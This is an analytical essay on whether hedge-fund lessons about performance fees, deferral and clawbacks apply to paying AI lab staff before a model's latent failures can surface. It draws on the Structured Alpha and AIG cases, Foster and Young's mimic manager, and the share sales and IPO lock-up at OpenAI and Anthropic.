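# Deferred pay and clawbacks for AI developers: what hedge-fund fees show about rewarding releases that may fail catastrophically

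## The argument and the terms it uses

Deferred pay and clawbacks let an employer withhold or recover a reward when the work behind it turns out badly. They matter most in jobs where failure takes longer to appear than success. Finance has long experience of this problem. A hedge fund, which is a private investment pool open mainly to institutions and rich individuals, usually pays its manager a share of each year's profits, and the manager keeps that money even if the fund later collapses. Companies that build advanced AI models may similarly pay their staff around the time of a model's release, before its worst harms, if any, appear. The question is whether the remedies that finance has tried would also work for AI developers.

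### A fund manager and an AI developer

Gregoire Tournant was chief investment officer of Structured Alpha, a group of hedge funds at the US asset-management arm of the German insurer Allianz. The funds sold put options, contracts that pay their holder if the market falls below a set level. The seller collects a small sum in ordinary times and owes a large one in a crash. Tournant and his colleagues told investors that the funds limited this risk by also buying protective options, with trigger levels 10% to 25% below the market.

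According to the US Department of Justice's indictment of Tournant, the funds charged no flat management fee and took 30% of each quarter's return above a benchmark index. Buying protection reduced each quarter's returns, and therefore the fees. From late 2015 Tournant had the team buy cheaper options. At one of the funds, their trigger levels were often more than 30% below the market, and from 2018 often more than 40%. The savings raised every quarter's results. With this weaker protection, the funds lost more than $7 billion in the pandemic crash of March 2020, including over $3.2 billion of investors' principal, and then shut down. Tournant was paid more than $60 million over the period the indictment covers. Claims Journal's *Allianz to Pay $6B in US Fraud Case, Fund Manager Charged* (2022) put his pay for 2019, the last full year before the collapse, at $13 million.

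This case involved fraud, but the argument about pay does not depend on fraud. Tournant pleaded guilty in 2024 and received 18 months of home confinement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Allianz Fund Manager Avoids Jail Over $3 Billion Collapse* (2024). The SEC's *Gregoire P. Tournant; Trevor L. Taylor; Stephen G. Bond-Nelson* (2025), a notice from the US securities regulator, records that he forfeited about $17.6 million. Recovering some of the money therefore took a criminal prosecution. A manager who had disclosed the thin protection, taken the same fees and suffered the same crash would presumably have kept all the fees.

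A larger example from the 2008 financial crisis is the London unit of the American insurer AIG, which sold credit default swaps, contracts that insure lenders against default. *Clawbacks, fake alpha and tail risk* (2008), a blog post from the month of AIG's rescue, reports that 377 people in the unit shared between $423 million and $616 million a year from 2001, and that the unit's contracts then brought down a company of 116,000 employees. The post proposed holding bonuses back or clawing them back.

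The AI example has to be partly hypothetical. In August 2025, just before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI awarded bonuses to about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of its full-time staff. NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* reported that OpenAI would pay the bonuses in quarterly instalments over two years, with millions of dollars for top researchers and hundreds of thousands for engineers. If a severe defect in GPT-5 came to light in 2028, the employees would already have had every instalment for months. The timing is similar to that of Tournant's fee, but his fee was a share of the gains from the risky position, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained the bonuses by the competition for talent.

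### The Taleb distribution

The bets that Tournant and the AIG unit made follow a Taleb distribution, a pattern of returns with a high chance of a modest gain and a small chance of a very large loss in any period. That wording follows a March 2008 column on the future of hedge funds by Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times*, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Are Hedge Funds a Scam?* (2008). The economist John Kay had used the term five years earlier, in *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers* (2003), though he and Wolf often get joint credit for it. Kay took the idea from *Fooled by Randomness*, by the trader and author Nassim Nicholas Taleb, and named the pattern after him.

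Kay's example was a driver on a French country road who tailgates and overtakes on the inside. The manoeuvre almost always gains the driver a little, but once in a long while it ends with an ambulance. Kay argued that people carry on because they find it easy to separate the losses from the profits. They see the crash as a freak event, much as accountants set "exceptional items" aside from ordinary earnings. Organisations make the same mistake when they treat someone with steady small gains as reliable and promote that person until the crash comes. In a later column, *Tailgaters blight markets and motorways*, Kay added that seeing an accident makes drivers more careful, but not for long.

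Unlike the fund manager, the driver is in the car and bears the loss personally. A Taleb distribution describes a bet, and people may take such bets foolishly with their own money or lives. The incentive problem arises only when someone else bears the loss. Wolf's column therefore treated the shape of the returns and the system of reward as separate problems, and illustrated them with a fund that has no skill but looks brilliant for years.

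In a 2004 paper in the *Journal of Behavioral Finance*, Taleb observed that hedge funds collect their pay annually, while disasters come, say, every four or five years, and the manager does not repay the fee. He made a similar argument from the investor's side that year at a seminar for women in the hedge-fund business. Kurdas (2004) reported in *Hedge Fund Returns* that he called success in managing money mostly chance and disasters inevitable.

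Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, put the point in general form. With their notation slightly simplified, a manager's total pay is

γ × the sum, over all periods before τ, of q × max(x − K, 0)

Here x is the profit in a period, K is the hurdle that the profit must clear, q is the size of the position, and γ is the manager's share, between 0 and 1. The payments stop at time τ, when accumulated results fall below some minimum. The "max" means that a bad period counts as zero, however bad it is. A catastrophe therefore affects the manager's pay only by ending the payments. For a given average result, the manager does best by concentrating the losses in a rare event, because the gains then come more often and the payments tend to last longer. Taleb and Sandis do count a damaged reputation, which lowers future earnings, as a real cost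 to the manager, but they are concerned with cases where the gains are too large for that cost to matter, or where the manager can shift the blame.

### Why the average is hard to judge

An investor would struggle to spot such a bet by working out whether it makes money on average. If a bet wins $1 nearly every time and loses $500 otherwise, its average result depends on the probability of the loss, which is very difficult to measure. The table gives the average result for three such probabilities, along with the chance that a run of independent bets shows no loss.

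| Chance of losing $500 | Average result per bet | No loss in 250 bets | No loss in 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | gain of about 50 cents | 78% | 37% |
| 0.2% | almost exactly zero | 61% | 14% |
| 0.3% | loss of about 50 cents | 47% | 5% |

A change of two in a thousand in the chance of a loss turns a good bet into a bad one. At one bet per trading day, the bad version has nearly an even chance of getting through a year, or about 250 bets, without a loss. A clean year is therefore only weak evidence that the bet is sound. The good version gets through 1,000 bets without a loss little more than a third of the time, so a loss in that span doesn't prove much either. *Fooled by Randomness* gives a starker example, reproduced in a reader's summary, Aure's Notes, of a gamble with 999 chances in 1,000 of winning $1 and one chance of losing $10,000. The player almost always wins but loses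 about $9 per round on average.

A manager who receives 20 cents of every $1 win and bears none of the $500 loss earns an average of about 20 cents a bet in all three rows of the table. The manager therefore has no financial reason to find out which row applies, though the investor badly needs to know.

### The vocabulary of pay

Those 20 cents are a performance fee, a share of a fund's profits, often 20%, that its manager usually takes once a year. If an investor's $1 million grows by 10%, the manager takes $20,000 of the $100,000 gain. Funds commonly add a high-water mark, a rule that the manager earns a performance fee only on gains above the fund's previous peak value. If a fund falls from a peak of $100 million to $80 million and climbs back, the manager earns no performance fee on the climb. The rule prevents the manager from charging twice for the same gain, but it doesn't return the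 fees investors paid before the fall.

Deferral means holding back pay already awarded until a set date. Until then, the employer can apply malus, which means cancelling the deferred pay. Clawback means taking back pay that the employee has already received. With malus the employer still has the money, while with clawback it has to recover it from someone who may have spent it. The employer also cannot apply malus to shares that an employee owns outright but may not yet sell, because it has already handed them over. The holding period is the time during which the employer can still use malus or clawback.

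Vesting is the schedule on which shares promised to an employee become the employee's own. It resembles deferral, but it usually requires the employee to stay in the job, and a defect in the work does not normally stop the shares from vesting. Start-ups have traditionally begun the schedule with a "cliff". *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the standard version, in which a new employee waits a year for the first 25% of the package. OpenAI cut its wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December.

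### The argument in five premises

The argument for holding back AI developers' pay applies reasoning about hedge funds to AI labs. The finance half rests on a long literature. No one appears to have published a proposal to apply clawbacks to AI lab staff, so the steps about AI extend that literature and need their own evidence. The argument needs all five of its premises, though some could hold in part. The following sections test each one.

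1. Lab pay is settled before severe failures surface. Pay counts as settled once the employee owns it and the employer can no longer cancel it. What matters is how long that takes compared with the delay between a model's release and the discovery of serious harm. Salary and cash bonuses settle quickly. Shares in a private company are harder to classify, because staff may own them for years before a tender offer, an organised sale to investors or back to the company, lets them turn the shares into cash.

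2. Some releases carry a hidden rare loss. The danger has to be a latent failure, meaning a defect or danger present in the model at release whose harm shows only later. Taleb and Sandis use an old comparison here, the builder in Hammurabi's code, who answered with his life if a house fell and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the house than the client or the inspector, and the foundation is the best place to hide a weakness. An AI developer may know more than outsiders in the same way. It is also possible that nobody knows, the developer included, which would make the release a gamble of a different kind.

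3. A holding period would outlast the delay. If an employer can cancel pay for three years, a failure that surfaces in the fourth year costs the employee nothing. The Financial Stability Forum, an international body of financial authorities, adopted this idea for banks in April 2009. Its principles call for payout schedules that are sensitive to the time horizon of the risks. To follow that advice, someone has to be able to estimate the horizon.

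4. Losing the pay would change the decision. For this to hold, the people whose pay is at stake must have some say over the release, must suspect that something could go wrong, and must care enough about the money to act on the suspicion. Suspicion cannot be taken for granted. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran AIG's London unit, said he could not see a realistic scenario of "losing one dollar in any of those transactions". If Cassano believed that, the threat of a clawback would have had little to work on. Taleb and Sandis accept that exposure to losses deters only people who know they are hiding a risk. People who have fooled themselves carry on until a loss drives them out of business, which helps only if the world can afford the loss. Kay's driver is a further reason for doubt, since he stakes his own life and tailgates anyway.

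5. Employers would let the rule bite. A company has to write the clause, keep it when recruits object, and then use it against its own staff. Each of these is costly when employees have a good outside option, meaning what they could earn by working elsewhere. Fortune (2025) attributed the end of OpenAI's vesting cliff to the contest for AI researchers and noted that a rival, xAI, had reportedly made a similar change. Wolf's column raised a related worry about funds, drawn from work by the academics Dean Foster and Peyton Young: a clawback harsh enough to keep unskilled managers away would discourage skilled ones as well. An employer that profits from a risky release may, besides, have no wish to punish the people who made it.

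## How annual fees pay a fund manager before the loss arrives

### A manager called Oz

A fund manager can collect large fees for years from a strategy that gives investors no more than they could have got from government debt. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) illustrates this with an invented manager called Oz. He raises $100 million for a five-year fund and promises to beat one-year US government debt, which yields 4%, by at least 10 percentage points a year. Investors may leave at the end of each year. Each year Oz charges the customary "two and twenty", a management fee of 2% of the fund plus a performance fee of 20% of whatever the fund earns above the 4%.

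1. Oz picks an event with a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market, and sells options on it. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a fair price is $100,000.
2. He puts the investors' money and the proceeds from the options into one-year Treasury bills, and sets these aside to cover what he may owe. If he sells c options, he holds 100 + 0.1c million dollars and may owe c million. He can therefore sell about 111 options and still cover every one.
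3. At the end of the year he collects the interest and settles with the option buyers.

There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and Oz owes the buyers nothing. In that case, the bills have grown to about $115.5 million, a return of 15.5%. Oz takes a $2 million management fee and a $2.3 million performance fee, and the investors are 11.2% richer. If the event does happen, which has a 10% chance, Oz pays out $111 million and about $4.5 million remains. He still takes his management fee. Foster and Young suggest that he might then close the fund and open another under a new name.

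The table follows the fund for as long as the event does not happen.

| Year | Fund at start of year | Oz's fees for the year | Chance of no crash so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100.0 million | $4.3 million | 90% |
| 2 | $111.2 million | $4.8 million | 81% |
| 3 | $123.7 million | $5.3 million | 73% |
| 4 | $137.5 million | $5.9 million | 66% |
| 5 | $152.9 million | $6.6 million | 59% |

The fund's growth almost exactly offsets the risk of a crash, because 0.9 × 1.112 is just over 1. Oz can therefore expect about $3.9 million in good-year fees from each of the five years, or more than $19 million in total. There is a 59% chance that no crash happens, in which case Oz collects nearly $27 million and nobody learns what he was doing. If the crash comes in the fifth year, he keeps about $20 million from the first four, while investors who put in $100 million at the beginning get back less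 than $7 million.

The fund's first-year return before fees, averaged over good and bad outcomes, is about 4.4%, hardly more than Treasury bills pay. Oz's fees take about nine-tenths of that 4.4%.

Foster and Young doubt that any real manager uses a scheme this transparent, but they think more sophisticated versions are probably in use. One example, which they take from the economist Andrew Lo, is selling put options on the US stock market with trigger levels about 7% below the current price, which is similar to what Structured Alpha did. They also cite evidence from Vikas Agarwal and Narayan Naik that the returns of many share-trading hedge funds resemble those from selling such options. The resemblance doesn't prove that the managers chose the pattern deliberately. Whether they did makes little difference to investors, because the fee gives a con artist and a manager who wrongly believes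 in his own skill the same reason to run such a strategy.

*Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young, 2007), a newspaper version of the example, describes strategies like this as risky but not fraudulent, because a manager can always say that he disagreed with the market about the odds.

### Copying a skilled manager's record

Oz's method works for any record of success. Suppose a skilled manager beats a benchmark, such as a share index or a government bond, by the factors x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in n successive years, where a factor of 1.03 means beating it by 3%. According to Foster and Young's first theorem, a manager with no skill at all can produce the same record with probability

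1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)

The proof works one year at a time. Let the fund be worth w and the target factor be x, and ignore the benchmark's own return. The manager sells c options, each of which pays $1 with probability 1 − 1/x, at a fair price of 1 − 1/x dollars each. To cover the options, the manager needs c = w + c(1 − 1/x), which gives c = xw. With probability 1/x, the options pay nothing and the fund keeps xw, exactly the target. Otherwise, the fund's entire value goes to the option buyers. Repeating the sale each year multiplies the yearly probabilities. Oz is the case where x is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for five years.

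Foster and Young tabulate the chance that such a mimic survives.

| Faked excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of lasting ten years without a loss. An investor who initially thought that half of all managers with this target were mimics and the other half were reliably skilled should still put the chance that a manager is a mimic at about 43% after ten perfect years. More frequent reports would not help the investor tell them apart. If the fund published its returns every day, the manager would have to hit 365 small targets a year instead of one large one, but each would be easier to hit, and the chance of hitting them all would be the same.

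The second part of the theorem concerns fees. Suppose the skilled manager who beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years earns fees of M. The mimic has a 74% chance of earning M, so its expected fees are at least 0.74M. Before fees, the skilled manager's investors end up with 1.34 times what the benchmark would have given them, while the mimic's investors can expect only the benchmark return. If the benchmark's final value is set at $1, the skilled manager's fees are 0.74M for each dollar that investors can expect to have, and the mimic's expected fees are at least as high.

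Both parts assume that the manager can sell the options at a fair price, and trading costs would presumably worsen the odds a little. The theorem also covers only what an investor can learn from returns. Anyone who could see Oz's positions would quickly discover what he was doing. The part about fees also assumes that the contract has no penalty for losses, but Foster and Young (2010) find in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that the mimic's gains remain substantial even with postponed pay, clawbacks or penalties.

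### Why a high-water mark does not return the fee

A high-water mark does not protect investors from a manager like Oz. After his crash, the fund would have to grow more than twentyfold before he could charge another performance fee, and he has no reason to wait for that.

The rule also protects investors poorly against ordinary losses. If a fund starts at $100 million, gains $10 million in one year and loses it in the next, its manager collects a $2 million fee after the first year and keeps it. Investors get a credit for their loss, which is the right to make the lost money back without paying a second fee on it. The credit has value only if the fund stays open and the investors stay in.

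After losses, funds often close and investors often leave. *The Performance of Hedge Fund Performance Fees* (Ben-David, Birru and Rossi, 2021) studied 5,917 hedge funds from 1995 to 2016, most of which had a high-water mark. A manager whose fund is below its mark earns only the management fee until the losses are made good, but can escape this by closing the fund and starting again. Funds above their mark left the sample at a rate of about 3% a quarter or less, compared with 6% for funds 5% below it and 7% to 9% for funds 10% or more below it. Investors also withdrew about 4% of assets a quarter, net of new money, from funds that were down 10% or more. Funds did slightly better after investors took money out than after they put money in, so their timing was poor.

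Investors lost credits worth an estimated $24.2 billion when funds closed and another $25.6 billion when they withdrew their money. Together these equal 44% of all the performance fees managers collected. Investors could not have used every credit by staying, because many of the closed funds would probably have gone on producing mediocre returns.

### What investors paid

Over the 22 years, the funds made $228.2 billion in profits after management fees and above a minimum return. Their managers took $113.3 billion of that in performance fees, an effective rate of 49.6%, compared with an average contractual rate of 19.0%. Hedge funds publish their returns after fees, so Ben-David and colleagues had to estimate the fees. They assumed that a manager gives back any fee on gains that disappear within the same calendar year, which probably makes their estimate too low.

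The gap between 19% and 50% has two causes of about equal size, and only one involves managers keeping money they turn out not to have earned.

| Step | Performance fees as a share of profits |
|---|---|
| Fees on gains that the same fund did not later lose | 19.1% |
| After subtracting the losses of losing funds from total profits | 34.5% |
| Adding fees on gains later lost, where investors withdrew | 42.9% |
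| Adding fees on gains later lost, where the fund closed | 48.3% |
| Adding fees on gains later lost, where fund and investor remained | 49.6% |

The rise from 19.1% to 34.5% comes from holding several funds at once. An investor whose first fund gains $10 million and whose second loses $10 million has made nothing, but still owes the first manager a fee. That manager earned the fee and has nothing to repay. The remaining rise, to 49.6%, comes from managers who took fees on gains that their own funds later lost. Those fees came to $34.6 billion, or 31% of the total. If managers had repaid all of them and nobody had behaved differently, investors would still have paid an effective rate of 34.5%.

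The same distinction applies to the study's finding that losses eventually offset close to 60% of the gains on which managers charged fees. Those losses include later losses in the same fund and losses in other funds.

Managers whose funds did well over their lives did not receive most of the $34.6 billion. Of the 5,917 funds, 2,767 made no profit over their time in the sample but still collected performance fees averaging 0.79% of assets a year. Profitable funds collected 0.74% a year beyond what their lifetime results justified. From 1995 to the end of 2008, the funds together lost investors $1.3 billion, while their managers took nearly $51.9 billion in performance fees.

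The data show that the contract pays fees early and does not take them back, so a manager who wanted to sell hidden crash risk could keep the fees earned before the crash. But this is not evidence that managers were running Taleb distributions, because a fund with ordinary ups and downs will also earn fees in the good years and keep them through the bad ones.

LCH Research estimates that hedge funds have kept $1.8 trillion in fees of all kinds, about half their gains. In *Did Hedge Funds Steal Half Their Investors' Money?*, Brown (2025) calls the outrage over this estimate innumerate and points out that it is hard even to define which hedge funds such a total should include.

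### The private-equity comparison

Private-equity funds, which buy companies, property or loans and usually sell them some years later, also tend to charge 20% of profits. Ben-David and colleagues estimate an effective rate of 21.8% for 2,957 such funds in the United States. The rate is lowest for funds that lend money, at 20.3%, and highest for those that invest in property, at 26.0%.

Ben-David and colleagues link the result to the traditional private-equity contract, which they say "implicitly or explicitly" includes a long-term clawback. The clawback is implicit when the manager's share comes only after investors have had their money back, because there is then nothing to return. An explicit clawback is needed when the manager takes a share of the first successful sales, because later sales may go badly. They don't report how many private-equity contracts pay late or contain a clawback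 clause, or how often managers have repaid anything. Based on the comparison with private equity, they recommend that hedge funds accept clawbacks lasting at least one market cycle, for which they suggest seven years.

The gap between 50% and 22% is weaker evidence for that recommendation than it looks. Ben-David and colleagues say that the two kinds of fund are not directly comparable, because they are exposed to different risks, and that they regard neither as superior. Losses at private-equity funds offset 8.3% of the profits that other funds made and kept, compared with 44.5% among hedge funds. A sector with fewer losing funds will show a lower effective rate regardless of when its managers are paid. The study also reports that private-equity managers in every category kept exactly zero fees on gains they later lost. That zero seems to come from calculating fees on each fund's overall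 result. If so, the calculation assumes that late payment and clawbacks work perfectly.

An industry that pays managers their 20% share at the end has much less to recover than one that pays the same share every year, so the 20% rate is not itself the problem.

### Reputation, new money and the manager's own stake

Unlike Oz, most real managers have a career to protect and their own money in the fund, and defenders of the usual fee can argue that these restrain them.

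Good evidence shows that failure can hurt a manager's career. In *Career Risk and Market Discipline in Asset Management*, Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio followed 1,948 finance professionals. When a fund closed after persistently poor results, its top managers tended to move to lesser jobs and lost an average of $664,000 a year in pay. Ellul and Pagano suggest that this "stick" may correct for contracts in which pay responds far more to gains than to losses.

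This career penalty is poorly suited to Taleb distributions, however. Top managers suffered no such setback when their fund had performed normally before it closed, and mid-level staff suffered none in either case. Ellul and colleagues interpret this as employers distinguishing lost reputation from bad luck. A fund that sells crash risk does well until shortly before it collapses, so the collapse is easy to mistake for bad luck. The study does not examine such collapses separately, but extending its finding to them suggests that the penalty falls mainly on managers whose funds fail slowly.

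The risk of losing his reputation in a crash also deters a manager without skill less, because he could not have acquired that reputation honestly. If Oz held Treasury bills and charged 2%, he would make about $10 million over five years, provided his investors never noticed that they could buy the bills themselves. Selling options gives him an expected $19 million.

A skilled manager has more to lose if the fund fails. *The Economics of Hedge Funds* (Lan, Wang and Yang, 2013) models a manager with a profitable strategy who borrows less after losses to improve the fund's chance of survival, even though the manager has no personal dislike of risk. This is a good argument against the view that performance fees always encourage gambling. But it depends on losses arriving gradually enough for the manager to reduce risk, whereas Oz's fund goes from a record high to almost nothing in a single year.

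New money from investors makes staying in business more valuable, but it also rewards whatever makes recent returns look good. *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2016) estimates that for the average fund, the future fees that good results attract are worth at least 1.4 times the manager's direct reward, which is the performance fee plus the gain on the manager's own stake. Counting both, the manager gains at least 39 cents when investors gain a dollar. In a 2013 draft, Lim and colleagues found that an extra 10 percentage points of return in one year led to a 22% increase in assets from new investment over two years, and 40% for a fund in its first year. New investment responded most to the latest results and hardly at all to those more than two years old.

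These inflows add to the temptation to sell crash risk. The premiums raise this year's return, which attracts money this year and increases next year's fees. Foster and Young's $19 million excludes this effect because it assumes that Oz never attracts another investor. *The Journal of Finance* article *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* notes that strategies with very rare and large losses seem especially suited to passing off luck as skill. The prospect of losing future inflows would restrain a manager who expected to still be there when the crash came. Chondrogiannis, Freeman and Vivian (2023), in *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps?*, simulated a manager who chooses between a portfolio that allows for sudden market falls and a riskier one that ignores them. Under plausible conditions, the manager chose the riskier portfolio even though it was worse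 for the client, and the conflict of interest was sharpest when the manager expected to stay only a few years.

The most direct restraint on a manager is having their own money in the fund, since a crash destroys it along with everyone else's. Chondrogiannis and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Clare and others in which managers with a stake in their funds took less exposure to the main sources of market risk. Foster and Young are more doubtful, because a manager can offset the stake's risk with private trades, and because a fairly priced bet doesn't reduce the stake's value on average, so only a dislike of risk would hold the manager back. Most people dislike the risk of losing their savings, which suggests that a large stake matters more in practice than in Foster and Young's calculation.

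It is harder to establish how large managers' stakes in their own funds usually are. Lim and colleagues had no data on this in their draft, and assumed that managers invest nothing at the start but reinvest all their performance fees after tax. A manager who did that would in effect be deferring the fees, because a crash would take them too. Oz instead withdraws his fees every December, which the standard contract allows. If he had left them all in the fund, a crash in the fifth year would have cost him nearly everything he had earned in the first four.

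## Whether AI lab staff are paid before a release can be judged

Oz's fees were safe from a crash because he withdrew them every December. AI lab staff are paid partly in cash, which a later failure would not affect, and partly in shares, which it could make worthless. At Anthropic, at least, the shares are worth far more to staff than several years' salary. The first premise, that lab pay is settled before severe failures surface, is therefore true of the cash, but it becomes true of the shares only as staff sell them.

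### When each kind of pay becomes safe

An employee's vested shares can still lose their value in a later failure, until the employee sells them.

| Form of pay | When the employer can no longer cancel it | When a later failure can no longer reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Payday | Payday |
| Cash bonus | Payment of each instalment | Payment of each instalment |
| Signing award in cash | Payment, or the end of any minimum stay | The same |
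| Shares | Vesting | Sale |

An engineer paid a salary in March keeps it whatever happens to a model released in February. A signing award, a one-off payment for joining, is nearly as secure. Employers often require recruits to repay it if they leave within a set time, commonly about a year, so the industry is already familiar with clawbacks. But repayment depends on when the employee leaves, regardless of the quality of their work.

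OpenAI's August 2025 bonuses are a partial exception, because the company spread them over two years. If GPT-5 had turned out to be dangerous after one year, OpenAI would not yet have paid perhaps half of the money. It could have withheld that half only if the terms of the award allowed it, and such a term would have been a form of malus.

A lab could also punish the people responsible for a bad release by dismissing them, because employees who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested shares. This penalty would be crude, since a recent recruit might lose a great deal, a colleague whose shares had nearly all vested would lose little, and someone who had already left would lose nothing.

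A rule that tied bonuses or promotions to the launch of a model would make cash pay more like a performance fee. OpenAI's GPT-5 bonuses are weak evidence of such a rule, since Altman attributed them to the competition for talent. The larger reward for a successful launch probably comes through shares. Anthropic was worth $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion by the following June, Garfinkle reported in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026). Its revenue was by then running at $47 billion a year. Staff who held shares throughout gained from that growth whether or not they received a bonus for any particular model.

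### Share sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held tender offers, which let staff sell private shares for cash. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, counts at least eight sales at OpenAI in the five years to June 2026, or about one every seven or eight months. OpenAI staff received more than $9 billion from these sales. Anthropic, a younger company, held its first buyback in May 2025, when investors valued it at $58 billion, and another sale early in 2026. The table shows the most recent sales before Anthropic's stock-market listing.

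| Date | Company | Value of shares sold | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Less than the $5–6 billion that investors wanted to buy | $350 billion in the preceding funding round |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | $852 billion |

Through the August buyback and earlier sales, OpenAI's current and former staff have turned about $16 billion of shares into cash. If a model they had built by August causes a disaster in 2028, they will keep all of that money. The amounts come from *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that drew on The Information and on people with knowledge of the August deal.

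Anthropic's sale was smaller than investors had hoped. This may be because some staff expected a better price after a listing, according to 金融界. If so, they were right, because by late November 2026 the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, more than four times its value in the early-2026 round. Some of that increase was money from new investors.

Staff who hold on to their equity in this way are leaving their pay in the company, much as Oz could have left his fees in the fund. Unlike staff under a deferral rule, they can change their minds. An engineer who suspected a serious defect in a model could sell as much as possible at the next opportunity, and would then have little money at stake when the employer most needed that engineer to be careful. US law forbids employees to trade on important information that the buyer lacks, but a private suspicion is hard to prove.

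OpenAI also bought the shares itself in the August sale. In earlier sales, outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought them and took on the risk that the company might later collapse. In August that risk passed to the remaining shareholders, and the company now has $7 billion less to meet any future claims. That is modest next to the $122 billion it raised in March 2026, but a company that regularly bought out its staff would be paying them with money it might later need to cover harm from their work.

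### Anthropic's listing and the lock-up

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A newly listed company normally bars its existing shareholders from selling for a period called a lock-up. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* gives the usual length as 180 days and says Anthropic was considering a longer one.

Anthropic chose a staged lock-up that let staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day, as Dina reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). They can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes further share releases over the following year, roughly every two weeks after each earnings report,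 until holders can sell everything.

The first-day allowance covered up to 315 million shares held by current and former staff, consultants, and officers and directors other than the founders. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion. Wilson reports an estimate that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had together taken out $14 billion in private sales over five years, just over half that amount. How much of the allowance the holders used is unknown, because ordinary employees do not have to disclose their trades.

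Even so, most of the wealth remained in the company. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported total of $232 billion for the holdings of about 5,300 employees, an average of nearly $44 million each, though early employees presumably have far more than recent recruits. An employee with the average holding could have sold about $4.4 million on the first day and still had more than $39 million that depended on the company's future.

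The lock-up keeps staff exposed to the share price, but it is a weak substitute for a holding period. Lock-ups are usually meant to stop heavy selling from depressing the price, and this one does not let Anthropic apply malus to shares that staff already own. It also ends on a timetable unrelated to how long defects take to appear. Staff will probably be free to sell all their vested shares months before 2028.

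In the long run, a listing lets staff sell their shares sooner. Before the listing, Anthropic's staff depended on the company to organise a sale, which it had done only twice. Once the lock-up ends, they can sell on most trading days. OpenAI's staff may soon be able to do the same. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, and Altman told staff that he expected it to go public "within the next year", according to The News International's *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report* (2026). Listed companies are subject to US clawback rules for executives, but those rules concern misstated accounts.

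Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can already be paid before a release can be judged. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, pay many employees partly in publicly traded shares that vest in stages. Employees can usually sell these shares as soon as they vest, except in the periods around financial results when companies restrict trading by staff. A researcher who sells at every vesting date is therefore exposed to a later failure only through unvested shares.

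The shares that these researchers keep also lose less of their value if a model fails. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising and Meta nearly all of it, so a failure that might ruin a specialised AI lab could cost either company a small part of its value. Alphabet's share price also depends a little on a competitor's models, because Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to Dina. Shares in a big technology company are therefore weaker as deferred pay than shares in a specialised lab, because staff can sell them sooner and their price depends on much besides AI.

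### What an employee who sells a fifth still has at stake

Suppose an engineer at a listed lab owns 100,000 vested shares worth $80 each, or $8 million. She sells a fifth of them for $1.6 million and keeps the rest. A severe failure in a model she worked on may come to light later. The table ignores tax and assumes she sells no more shares in the meantime.

| What happens later | Cash from the sale | Value of unsold shares | Total |
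|---|---|---|---|
| No failure, share price unchanged | $1.6 million | $6.4 million | $8.0 million |
| A failure halves the share price | $1.6 million | $3.2 million | $4.8 million |
| A failure makes the shares worthless | $1.6 million | $0 | $1.6 million |
| A failure harms outsiders, share price unchanged | $1.6 million | $6.4 million | $8.0 million |

If the company collapses, the engineer loses 80% of her holding, a much heavier penalty than Oz faces, since he loses only the fees he might have earned in future. For failures that threaten the company's survival, her unsold shares already do much of what deferred pay is meant to do, without needing a contract clause.

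The last row of the table shows where they stop working. A share price falls when investors expect the company to earn less, and harm to other people lowers those earnings only if the company has to bear some of the cost, for example through compensation, fines, lost customers or new restrictions on its products. If nobody can trace the harm to the company, or the law does not make it pay, the engineer's shares are worth as much as before. Limited liability also limits the engineer's loss, because a share cannot fall below zero even if the harm is many times what the company is worth.

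A very large company can also absorb harm that would be catastrophic for anyone else. Structured Alpha's funds lost $7 billion. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused that much damage and paid for all of it, it would lose a little under 0.5% of its value, and the engineer's remaining $6.4 million would fall by about $30,000. Investors might react far more strongly than the payment alone would justify, because a disaster could frighten customers or lead a government to suspend a model. The penalty on staff would then depend mainly on investors' reaction and only loosely on the damage.

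According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. This duty may lead its directors to hold back a profitable release that would harm others, but it does not reduce the value of an employee's shares when a release causes such harm.

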